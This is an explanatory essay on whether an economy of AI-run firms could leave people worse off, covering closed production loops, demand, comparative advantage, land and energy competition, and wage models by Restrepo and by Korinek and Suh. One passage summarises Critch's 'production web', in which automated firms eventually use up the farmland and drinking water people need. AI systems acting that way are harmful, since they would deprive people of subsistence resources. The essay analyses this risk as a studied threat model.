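# Could an economy of AI-run firms leave people worse off? Trade, resources and property

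## What an economy of AI-run firms is and how people would live in it

In an economy of AI-run firms, AI systems would manage companies, do their work and choose their investments, and the companies would trade mostly with one another. People could still own all the shares, because "AI-run" refers only to who runs a company. The economy would be fully automated if these firms could produce everything, including more machines, without human labour. No such economy exists. AI developers have tested models as managers of small shops, a much simpler task than running a steelworks. The scenario interests economists because most people live on their wages, and full automation would end the need for their work without necessarily providing another source of income.

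In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described how a company might come to operate without people, one profitable step at a time. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software. An automated investment fund takes over its shares. Finally, the company stops supplying family cars and makes batteries for trucks that haul raw materials between other automated companies.

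The smallest closed loop in the essay consists of a firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses mining robots to produce steel. In a three-firm example with invented numbers, a mine sells ore to a steelmaker, the steelmaker sells steel to a robot maker, and the robot maker sells robots to the mine and the steelmaker. The three firms start with ten robots, which wear out within a year but do enough work to make twelve new ones. If the firms keep putting the extra robots to work, the stock grows by 20% a year and reaches about 62 robots after ten years, without any person buying anything.

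In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a "production web" that links automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies need no outside input. People benefit at first because the web sells them many cheap goods, but they are harmed later, when the machines use up farmland and drinking water. The economist Anton Korinek has also formally modeled an economy made up only of machines.

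### Would the firms run out of customers?

The usual reply is that companies need customers and customers need wages. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), a column on the website of US senator Bernie Sanders, raises the question of where demand will come from if AI erodes the middle class and much of the working class. Some people find this comforting, because they think the owners of AI would have to provide everyone else with money to avoid going bankrupt, while others predict a collapse.

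The worry is more than a century old. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg (1913) objected to a diagram of Marx's in which coal production expands to support more iron production, which expands to support more machine-building, and so on. She asked for whose sake the owners produce if they do not consume the product. Her main target was the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, whom she quotes at length. He argued that total demand can grow while human consumption falls, so long as industries expand in the right proportions, because every new good is purchasing power for some other good. Luxemburg called this a "merry-go-round in thin air", and thought it absurd to picture capitalists as "fanatical supporters of an expansion of production for production's sake".

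Luxemburg had a point about human capitalists. But someone could build an AI-run firm to do just that, and then Tugan-Baranovsky's arithmetic works. In the loop above, every robot is sold every year.

cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, gets to the same place faster. Anyone with a store of food can find lions willing to eat it, and nobody makes a business of that, because lions give little back. Demand matters to a seller only when the buyer has something the seller wants. A steelmaker that can pay for robots is a customer. A person with nothing to offer is, commercially, a lion. What keeps such an economy turning, on cousin_it's account, is growth: a firm uses its land to produce goods, sells them to other firms and acquires more land.

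In the same post, wild animals offer a factory owner twigs in exchange for leaving them the local water. The owner refuses because of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource one way. A family that keeps its spare room as a study, when a lodger would pay $600 a month for it, gives up $600 a month. If the owner left the water to the animals, he would similarly give up the goods the factory makes with it, and other companies will pay more for those goods than the twigs are worth.

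Alexander had doubts about his own loop. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so every chain of orders should end in something a person wants. People should also ultimately own the shares, however many funds stand in between. He allowed for exceptions, such as a loop that forms by accident, or a hundred layers of companies that each serve the layer below slightly wrongly. This is a good argument about how companies originate, but whether it still holds later depends on whether the owners can take money out, and a firm that reinvests everything pays them nothing in the meantime.

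A loop without people can therefore run, but that does not make it a success. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, models production with no human labour or management. The net output of each good is its natural supply plus what production adds, minus what production uses up. McAllester sets the economy the goal of maximising the net output that reaches consumers, weighted by the prices they pay. A loop that feeds every robot back into itself scores zero. This goal is an assumption, though, and firms in a market have reason to pursue it only as far as people have money to spend. McAllester compares purchases to votes, which leaves people with no income without a vote, and concedes that the rich have more votes than others.

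Purchases between firms already drive a good deal of economic growth. American investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 3.8% for consumer spending (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate that AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% growth, after subtracting the drag from imported equipment (reported in Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). This is weak evidence for a self-contained machine economy, because the companies building data centres expect people and human-run businesses to pay for the service in the end.

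The demand objection also has a much more careful version. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of N identical competing firms. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm the amount s. It also costs the industry some sales, because the worker now has less to spend. That loss is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods, and η the share of lost wages that new jobs or transfers make good. The firm that lays the worker off bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest. If each further job is harder to automate, at a rate k, every firm automates the share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. Acting together, the firms would stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

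In the authors' illustration AI costs 30% of the wage, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and there are very many firms. Take the wage as 1, so that s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35, and set k at 1. The firms automate 70% of jobs when 35% would have maximised their joint profit. At 70%, workers' income is down by 49% and profits are no higher than if nobody had automated anything. No firm can escape by holding back, since automating pays whatever the others do. (A follow-up, *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), treats the loss of demand as a coordination problem instead, in which a firm's best choice does depend on what the others choose.)

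In the model's baseline, every firm makes the same quantity of goods before and after the layoffs. When spending falls, the price falls and the goods still sell, so production does not collapse. The baseline also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend there, the problem shrinks, and it disappears if owners spend the fraction ℓ/s of their income there, which is one half on the numbers above. They consider spending on that scale implausible, and they are probably right about groceries and haircuts. But owners can also buy machines, and the model has only one industry, so it leaves out the firms that build them. They expect further industries to make matters worse, because layoffs in one would cut sales in all. That follows for industries that sell to households, but much less clearly for a steelmaker whose customers are robot makers.

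For the economy as a whole, Brian Albrecht (2026) points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody, and that owners save what they don't consume, which finances investment. But savings can build up without anyone wanting to invest them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas explores how bad that could get by imagining an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over both trades, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day, though its machines could produce 10,000.

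In Imas's numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If labour's share of income drops from 60% to 5% and no savings turn into investment, output falls from 100 to about 52. When Imas adds investment, he finds that it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to prevent a slump, which he thinks is unrealistic unless many new profitable investments appear. He concludes that AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. The case for a slump is even weaker in a fully automated economy, because machines that build machines are a large new outlet for investment.

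People also matter to the economy as savers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI labour are enough to fund further automation. Until then, automating too fast can cut wages and, with them, the savings that fund more automation. After that point, automation no longer needs workers' savings. A shortage of customers or savers could therefore slow the transition, perhaps painfully, but neither shortage obliges AI-run firms to keep people supplied after the transition is over.

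### What people would live on

If firms do not need people as customers, people's living standards depend on what they can pay with and what things cost:

real income = (wages + rent + capital income + transfers) ÷ price of what people need

Most people today live mainly on wages. In a competitive market, wages depend on marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input, such as an hour of work. If a third baker adds $20 an hour to a bakery's sales after the cost of flour, the bakery will pay that baker at most $20 an hour, even if the baker needs more to cover their bills.

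Rent is what the owner of a scarce resource earns from its use. A parking space next to a stadium may earn its owner $40 on a match day for no effort, because nobody can add another space in the same spot. Capital income means dividends, interest and profits, and transfers are pensions, benefits and gifts.

How much of each a person gets depends on their endowment, which is everything they own before any trade: labour, land, capital and claims on others. When children swap food at school, each child's endowment is the lunch they brought. A child who brought only carrots may still go hungry, however well they bargain.

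The figures below are invented. They are for one person, in dollars a year. One basket is a year's subsistence, the minimum food, shelter and energy a person needs to live.

| Situation | Wages | Rent | Capital income | Transfers | Price of a basket | Baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 | 2.0 |
| Wages vanish, nothing else changes | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 |
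| Wages vanish, property pays more, goods get cheaper | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3.0 |
| As above, but firms bid up land and energy | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 0.7 |
| Wages vanish, goods get cheaper, land and shares are gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.3 |

The person is richest in a case with no wages, so a forecast of wages is not enough to predict welfare. The possible harms affect different parts of the formula. Automation of work lowers the wage term. Competition for land and energy raises the price in the denominator, but also raises rent for people who own some of either. Loss of ownership removes both rent and capital income. Exclusion from trade also affects the price, because if AI-run firms will not deal with people, they cannot buy the $15,000 basket and must pay whatever it costs to make things among themselves.

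Ikeuchi (2026), in *Economics in the Age of AI*, expects the price of land, good locations and energy to be a problem even after full automation, because these will stay scarce when ordinary goods no longer are. American housing may be a small early example, as investment in it fell by 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres crowded out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both explanations could be true, and the figure alone is not enough to separate their effects.

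### Worse off than what?

Suppose the person in the table ends up with 2.2 baskets, up from 2.0 today. If ordinary growth without AI would have brought 2.5 by then, AI has still left them poorer than they would have been. They are well above subsistence, which is one basket, but they may be thousands of times poorer than the AI-run firms around them. "Worse off" could refer to any of these comparisons, and evidence for one can be useless for another. For example, everybody could live better than they do now and still be much poorer than the AI-run firms.

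The economist Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, compares the future with a world in which AI never arrived. *Robots Are Us*, which he wrote with Seth Benzell and two others, models an economy in which software stays in use after its authors are gone and competes with young programmers. Wages rise, then fall. The young save less, and the stock of capital shrinks. In one simulation that Imas reports, national income rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while wages drop by a quarter and long-run welfare by 16.5%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves welfare permanently higher. Even in the bad case, the first generation gains, but its descendants are worse off.

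It also matters which people gain and which lose. Suppose ten people have two baskets each. If nine of them fall to one basket and the tenth rises to twenty, the average goes up from 2.0 to 2.9, even though nine of the ten have lost half of what they had. National output is an even worse guide, because it includes the robots that the mine buys as investment, whether or not anyone gets more baskets.

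## What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists usually answer the fear that better machines will leave people with nothing to sell with the theory of comparative advantage. David Ricardo, who published the theory in 1817, showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The theory is correct, but it guarantees less than people often assume.

In *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. England needs 100 men for a year to make the cloth and 120 to make the wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal still saves the labour of ten men by using 80 to make wine and trading it for English cloth. England gains too, because it trades cloth made by 100 men for wine that it would have needed 120 men to make.

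The trade benefits both countries because their opportunity costs differ. In England, making the wine takes 1.2 times as much labour as making the cloth, but in Portugal it takes only 0.89 times as much. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth to make wine than England would, which means it has a comparative advantage in wine. England gives up less wine to make cloth, so it has a comparative advantage in cloth even though it needs more labour than Portugal to make it.

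Machines can take Portugal's place in the example. In the invented figures below, a machine is ten times as good as a person at care and a hundred times as good at software.

| | Care made in an hour | Software made in an hour | Opportunity cost of one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 unit of software |
| Machine | 10 | 100 | 10 units of software |

People have a comparative advantage in care. Suppose someone can produce one unit of either care or software per hour, works 11 hours, and wants equal amounts of both. Alone, they can make 5.5 units of each. If one unit of care sells for 10 units of software, they can spend all 11 hours on care, sell one unit, and have 10 units of each. An hour of their work then gets them 10 units of software instead of 1.

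But it still buys only one unit of care. This person's standard of living has risen by 82%, not tenfold, and someone who wanted only care would have gained nothing.

### Why the price is 10

Both sides could accept any price for care between 1 and 10 units of software. The price within that range depends on how many machines there are. Suppose people have 1,000 hours of work to offer, and buyers always want one unit of software with each unit of care.

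| Machine-hours | People make | Machines make | Price of care, in software | An hour of human work earns, in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 care, 250 software | 500 software | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 care | 1,000 software | between 1 and 10 | between 1 and 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 care | 9,000 care, 10,000 software | 10 | 10 |

With only 5 machine-hours, people have to write some of the software themselves. If care paid better than software, human programmers would switch to care until the two paid the same. The price therefore stays at 1, and the machines' owners get the whole gain from trade.

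With 1,000 machine-hours, machines do both jobs. If care sold for 12 units of software, a machine could earn 120 an hour from care and 100 from software, so its owner would switch it to care and the price of care would fall. At a price of 8, a machine would earn 80 from care, so owners would switch machines to software and the price would rise. The price of care therefore settles at 10.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that machines will leave some job entirely to humans, though people sometimes take it to mean this. In a footnote to *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) explains that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the last row of the table, machines provide nine-tenths of the care, and people doing the same job earn ten times what they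 earned when machines were scarce.

At a price of 10, people get the whole gain from trade. The machines' owners do only as well as they would without this trade, so even a small cost of dealing with people would have to come out of people's pay.

The gain also depends on machines being better at some things than at others. If the machine had made 100 units of care an hour, making a unit of care would have meant giving up 1 unit of software whoever made it, and trade would not have helped anyone. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes this exception, but otherwise expects wages to rise in the most straightforward models. It compares the situation to that of Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. The essay also allows that wages could fall to zero for other reasons.

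### Smith's argument from limited compute

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) is the best-known piece that applies comparative advantage to AI. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work, often much the same work as today. His reason is what he calls a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to one producer and not to the other. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because his hours are limited and better spent on deals. AI is limited by compute, the computing capacity available to run it, which human brains and muscles don't use.

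In Smith's example, one gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less. The human doctor therefore gets the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

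This works only as long as engineering can use all the compute at $2,000 a gigaflop. Suppose the most valuable engineering work runs out and the price of compute falls to $500. The patient can then pay $500 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 and come out $500 ahead, while a free appointment with a human doctor would leave the patient only $200 ahead. On these figures, a patient who needs one appointment will pay a human doctor something only if compute costs more than $800. The doctor would have a comparative advantage in some other job, but that job might pay much less.

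Steve Newman (2024) makes a similar objection in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that people would not choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Two mediocre operations cannot replace a good one. Ricardo did not face this problem with wine, because two small barrels can replace a large one. Newman also points out that a worse worker can waste the other resources a job uses, as when a delivery driver crashes a van.

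Radiology is a more familiar example. According to Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, software has overtaken radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists still talk to patients, coordinate with other clinicians and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. This is an easier case than Smith's because image-reading software doesn't do those other tasks, whereas AGI, meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work, could.

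When some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for any of this to matter, Smith replied that no amount of abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would want more from AI and so drive up the value of AI's best uses. He is half right, because in the care example abundance alone does no harm but can't push pay above 10 units of software an hour either. An hour of human work would still be worth 10 units with a thousand times as many machines, and machines would take over the care work at any higher price. Restrepo finds a similar ceiling in a far more general model, where a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replicate their work.

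In a new introduction to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished in 2026, Smith explains that he had meant good jobs for everyone were possible if something limited AI without limiting people. Many readers had taken the essay as a promise of such jobs. Smith writes that the real economic danger is that AI will take so much land and energy that too little is left for people. He therefore favours some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders wants.

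The original essay included this exception and used horses as a warning. Smith thought people might escape it because of Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen like that, so he inferred that compute is limited by something else, which people don't need to live. But the supply of chips can grow even if factories are expensive. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. In a fully automated economy, AI-run firms could also build the chip factories.

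### Work without a living wage

Barnett's main objection is that the theory doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. People may gain by specialising and trading and still earn too little to buy food. He points out that anyone can find a job by agreeing to work for almost nothing, so the promise that there will always be jobs is not much comfort. He limits this objection to wages, since people with dividends or government benefits could live well on very low pay.

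Charles Dillon makes the same objection in a reply published alongside *AGI will not make labor worthless* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone gets paid. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet, yet every one of them has a comparative advantage in something. These figures don't show that trade made anyone poor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that human labour would keep some value, but thinks it may be worth less than a person's subsistence. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 post, adds that the theory implies nothing about the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

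The critics also reject the idea that the number of AI workers is fixed. Ricardo could take the population of Portugal as given, but a company that wants another AI worker can build one. Adding machines does no harm in the care example because they need nothing that people need, but real machines do need such things. Commenters on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argue that the inputs that keep a person alive could be used to produce more AI labour instead.

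Suppose that a machine-hour takes one unit of energy, and that a person needs one unit of energy for each hour they work, including the energy used to grow their food. While energy is plentiful, a unit costs 2 units of software. A carer earns 10 units of software an hour, pays 2 for energy and lives on the rest. Then companies build so many machines that energy is all that limits production. A machine can turn one unit of energy into 100 units of software, so companies bid the price of energy up to 100. The carer still earns 10 and still has a comparative advantage in care, but can now afford only a tenth of the energy they need.

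Smith expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's use of energy or taxing its owners. Newman rightly replies that this is a different argument, because it relies on politics rather than economics. Governments may well refuse to let people starve, but comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that they will.

### The exact guarantee

The carer's problem is that they have to buy their energy. If they owned one unit, they could use it to live as before or sell it for 100 units of software. An accurate statement of the theorem therefore has to mention what people own. A person who keeps the same resources and may refuse to trade does no worse than in self-sufficiency, which here means living without trade with the AI economy.

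The proof is short. Let S be everything the person could make and consume alone, and T everything they could get by trading. The chance to trade adds options without removing any, so

best option in S or T ≥ best option in S

This is true however productive the machines are, and even if AI-run firms keep the whole gain from trade. The same reasoning applies to a group of people who trade with one another, and their alternative to trading with AI-run firms is much better than that of someone living alone. But as Restrepo acknowledges, the reasoning fails if the group has to compete with the AI economy for other finite resources.

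Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will be as well off as they were before. In an imaginary town, everyone can make 1 unit of care or 1 unit of software in an hour, except one programmer, who can make 1 unit of care or 4 of software. The table shows how much each person gets from an hour's work if everyone wants equal amounts of both goods.

| | Self-sufficient | Trading before machines | Trading after machines |
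|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.8 of each | 2.0 of each | 0.91 of each |
| Neighbour | 0.5 of each | 0.5 of each | 0.91 of each |

Before the machines arrive in the town, a unit of care trades for 1 unit of software, and the programmer trades half of the software they make each hour for care. Afterwards a unit of care trades for 10 units of software, and the programmer does best by becoming a carer. The programmer is still better off than if they were self-sufficient, as the theorem guarantees, but they have lost more than half of their previous income, while their neighbours have gained 82%.

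Ricardo knew that progress in one country could cause another to lose trade. In *On Foreign Trade*, he supposes that the English discover a better way to make wine, which lowers its price in England from £50 to £45, the same as in Portugal. Portugal's wine exports stop, although nothing has changed in Portugal. Elsewhere in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he writes that if a country permanently loses some of its usual imports, goods there will become scarcer and more expensive, and the country will suffer "considerable distress" as people change occupations. Smith also worries about that distress, and imagines medicine passing from people to AI and back again ten years later, after the medical schools have withered away.

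People can also lose the resources they would need to live without trade. A farmer who owns a field can turn down a data-centre developer and keep growing food. If a tenant farmer's landlord accepts the developer's offer, the tenant loses the field, even though nobody has taken anything the tenant owned. Most people in cities are like the tenant, since they own very little of what they would need to feed and house themselves without trade.

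Workers also depend on equipment that belongs to other people, who may move their money elsewhere. In *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo considers why English investors don't move their cloth business to Portugal, which in his example needs less labour for both goods. He answers that owners worry about capital they cannot directly control and dislike leaving home to live under a strange government, so most are content with lower profits in their own country. He adds that he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

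Without them, he says, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth. He imagines English labour moving there along with the capital. Workers who stayed behind would have less capital to work with. Within a country, by contrast, he expected capital to move quickly. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, investors would soon send their money to Yorkshire.

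Capital moves between companies with human staff and AI-run firms much more as it does between London and Yorkshire than between England and Portugal, because an investor can sell shares in one and buy shares in the other on the same afternoon. Suppose a nurse makes 1 unit of care an hour with a clinic's equipment and 0.2 without it. The equipment adds 0.8 units of care, which are worth 8 units of software. If investors can earn more than 8 units an hour by putting the same money into machines, they will close the clinic, and the nurse will earn the equivalent of 2 units of software an hour. A nurse who owns enough shares in the clinic may still be better off, because investors move their money only when it can earn more elsewhere.

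## What happens to wages when AI labour can be multiplied

In a fully automated economy, a company that wants more AI workers can buy more computers from other AI-run firms and run more copies of the AI. In one economic model of this growing labour supply, total wages never fall below their old level, and in another wages collapse. Both results can be true of the same economy because they compare wages with different starting points.

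### What an hour of human work is worth

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any kind of work. For each kind,

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute it takes to match one hour of a person's work. Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, so α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale).

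Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if it gets more bottleneck work or the price of that work rises without limit. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy and feeding people. Growth can continue without any more supplementary work, which may include hospitality, the arts and, he suspects, academic economics.

In the long run, firms automate all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people produced energy while AI did everything else. Adding compute would increase the output of everything except energy, so energy would become more valuable. Eventually, firms could earn more from a unit of compute by using it to produce energy than by using it for anything else, and they would move compute into energy production.

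This changes how people and machines combine. Today a second lorry is useless without a second driver, so each makes the other more productive. If lorries can drive themselves, ten human drivers and ninety driverless lorries deliver a hundred loads, and if the humans go home, ninety loads still arrive. When all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute.

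Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour, and AI needs 5 units to match an accountant's bookkeeping and 15 units to match the same accountant's advice to clients. The accountant will specialise in advice, which saves the most compute, and earn 15 × $2 = $30 an hour. A firm would use compute instead if the accountant asked for $31, and other firms would offer more if the pay were $29. A thousandfold increase in compute would not change this wage, because each unit would still produce $2.

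Better software can lower the accountant's pay. If AI comes to need only 3 units of compute to give the same advice, the accountant will go back to bookkeeping and earn about $10. But if every kind of work needs half as much compute, each unit will produce twice as much, and the accountant will still earn $30.

Supplementary work may stay human because it pays too little to be worth automating. Suppose it takes $40 of compute to replace an hour of a potter's work, but there are so many potters that customers pay only $12 for that hour. Firms won't automate pottery at that wage, but they would if potters' pay rose above $40.

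Wages therefore stay positive but stop growing with the economy, and the labour share, which can't exceed H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹, and that they could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do a person's work, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times today's total computing power, so people could still earn nearly all income when AGI arrives. At 10⁵⁴ operations a second, they would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income.

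How soon that happens depends on how fast compute grows, which Restrepo takes as given. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this a major omission in *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter. They point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They also expected some tasks to need vastly more compute, and gave the example of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI system had scored 16% and people averaged 62%. Later AI systems have scored far higher, which weakens that example. Their point about the cost of chips still stands, and slower growth in compute would delay the fall in the labour share.

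### The no-AI zone

An accountant could live on $30 an hour, but the argument so far doesn't rule out a wage of $3. Restrepo proves that wages can't fall, on average, below their pre-AI level. The proof relies on a no-AI zone, a group of people who produce and trade among themselves as they did before AI.

Suppose that workers produced and earned an average of $50,000 a year before AI. Now suppose 100 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce set up a no-AI zone. With constant returns to scale, a small copy of the old economy produces as much per person as the original, so they produce $5 million a year.

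The AI economy loses whatever those 100 people were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they were earning an average of $40,000, it loses $4 million, and total output rises by $1 million. But competitive firms would already have found that extra million. Somebody could have hired the same 100 people at $41,000 each to work in the old way, and kept the difference. The only wages that leave no such opportunity are those that average at least $50,000. In symbols, if n workers move, W₀ is the average wage before AI and W is the average wage now,

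n × W₀ ≤ n × W, so W ≥ W₀

The group has to be small because a worker's wage measures what the economy would lose if a few people left. If millions left, the loss per person would be larger.

This clever proof is correct, but its guarantee applies to workers on average, not to each worker. The programmer in the previous section's imaginary town lost more than half of their income while their neighbours gained.

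The starting point is also an economy with no compute or automation, unlike today's economy. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would necessarily gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

Restrepo's own account of the transition supports their doubt. People earn a scarcity premium while only they have the skill to do some bottleneck work. Once AI can do all their tasks, they lose the premium and earn only what the compute to replace them would cost. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better algorithms, total wages can drop suddenly, though never below their pre-AI level.

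The proof fails altogether if people need something else that is scarce, such as land. Suppose each worker in the old economy needs an acre, and together they produce $50,000 a year, of which the worker gets $40,000 and the landowner gets $10,000. AI-run firms then find a way to make $60,000 a year from the acre alone.

If a worker now moves to the no-AI zone with an acre, the zone produces $50,000, but the AI economy loses $60,000 from the land plus the worker's wage. The move reduces total output even if that wage is only $5,000, so competition no longer prevents a wage that low. The proof still guarantees only that the wage and the rent add up to at least $50,000.

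Restrepo accepts this limit but is not too worried by it. He argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. He adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

In the example, the total rises from $50,000 to $65,000. A worker who owns an acre gets all of it. A worker who owns no land sees their income fall from $40,000 to $5,000, and would have to pay $60,000 to rent the acre. Everyone is born owning their own labour, but not land, so the second guarantee is much weaker than the first.

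Restrepo's other reason, that AGI will make land and energy more plentiful, is a forecast and not part of the proof. Thompson and colleagues think scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth with or without AGI. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER summary of his research, Anton Korinek suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive while human labour becomes cheaper.

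Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive their marginal product. If the owners of AI become rich enough to dominate politics, they may be able to change how income is distributed, and people might then need transfers to maintain their standard of living.

### Why another model predicts a collapse

Korinek and Suh reached a much gloomier conclusion about wages than Restrepo in their earlier paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines learn to do tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Once a machine can do a task, a unit of capital does it as well as a unit of labour. Tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

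At first automation raises wages, because machines do the easy tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the rest. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into those that remain, until labour is no longer scarce. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91%, so labour stops being scarce before automation is complete. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages start to plunge when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and soon fall by about 85%.

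After that, output is A × (K + L), a sum like Restrepo's, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. The starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulations imply the incomes in the table below. The last row assumes that machines become able to do every remaining task at once, before anyone can add more capital.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wages | Income from capital | Total output |
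|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 61% (starting point) | 1.40 | 0.73 | 2.14 |
| All | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2.80 |

Wages fall by 64% from the middle row to the last, to exactly what they would have been without any automation. Restrepo's theorem therefore holds here too, since he compares the last row with the first. A person with a job today will care more about how the last row compares with the middle one.

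Total income rises by 31% even as wages fall. Everyone in the model is better off because everyone owns an equal amount of capital, but a real person who lives only on wages would lose almost two-thirds of their income.

Wages can also collapse without full automation, if automation outruns investment. Each newly automated task pushes workers into the tasks that remain, but every extra machine makes those remaining tasks more valuable. Suppose there will always be some tasks that only people can do, but their share shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, there are two thresholds:

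- If the share shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18% a year, capital can't keep up, and wages fall to the same low level as under full automation.

In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, the automation rate is 1% and wages grow by about 2% a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation takes over most tasks within a few years but leaves some that are much harder to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

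Where wages end up depends on what else changes. If AI also speeds up research, productivity (A) grows, and wages can grow with it even after a collapse. If production needs a fixed resource, wages eventually fall however slowly automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur, but they model each one separately, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

They also consider a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. This works in the model and reduces output only slightly at first. Eventually, though, it means giving up almost all of the output the economy could have produced, and with it the income people could have received in other ways.

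### Would people still pay for human work?

These predictions assume that a machine can replace any worker. Restrepo answers the objection that people want a human therapist or nurse by arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would really keep a sick child from a superhuman team of AI doctors because it lacked that touch.

Probably not, but Thompson and colleagues have a better example in professional sport. People watch athletes because the athletes are human, so a faster robot is no substitute. Because no amount of compute can replace the athlete, the ceiling on the athlete's wage disappears. The effect on everyone else depends on how much people would spend on things they value because a human does them.

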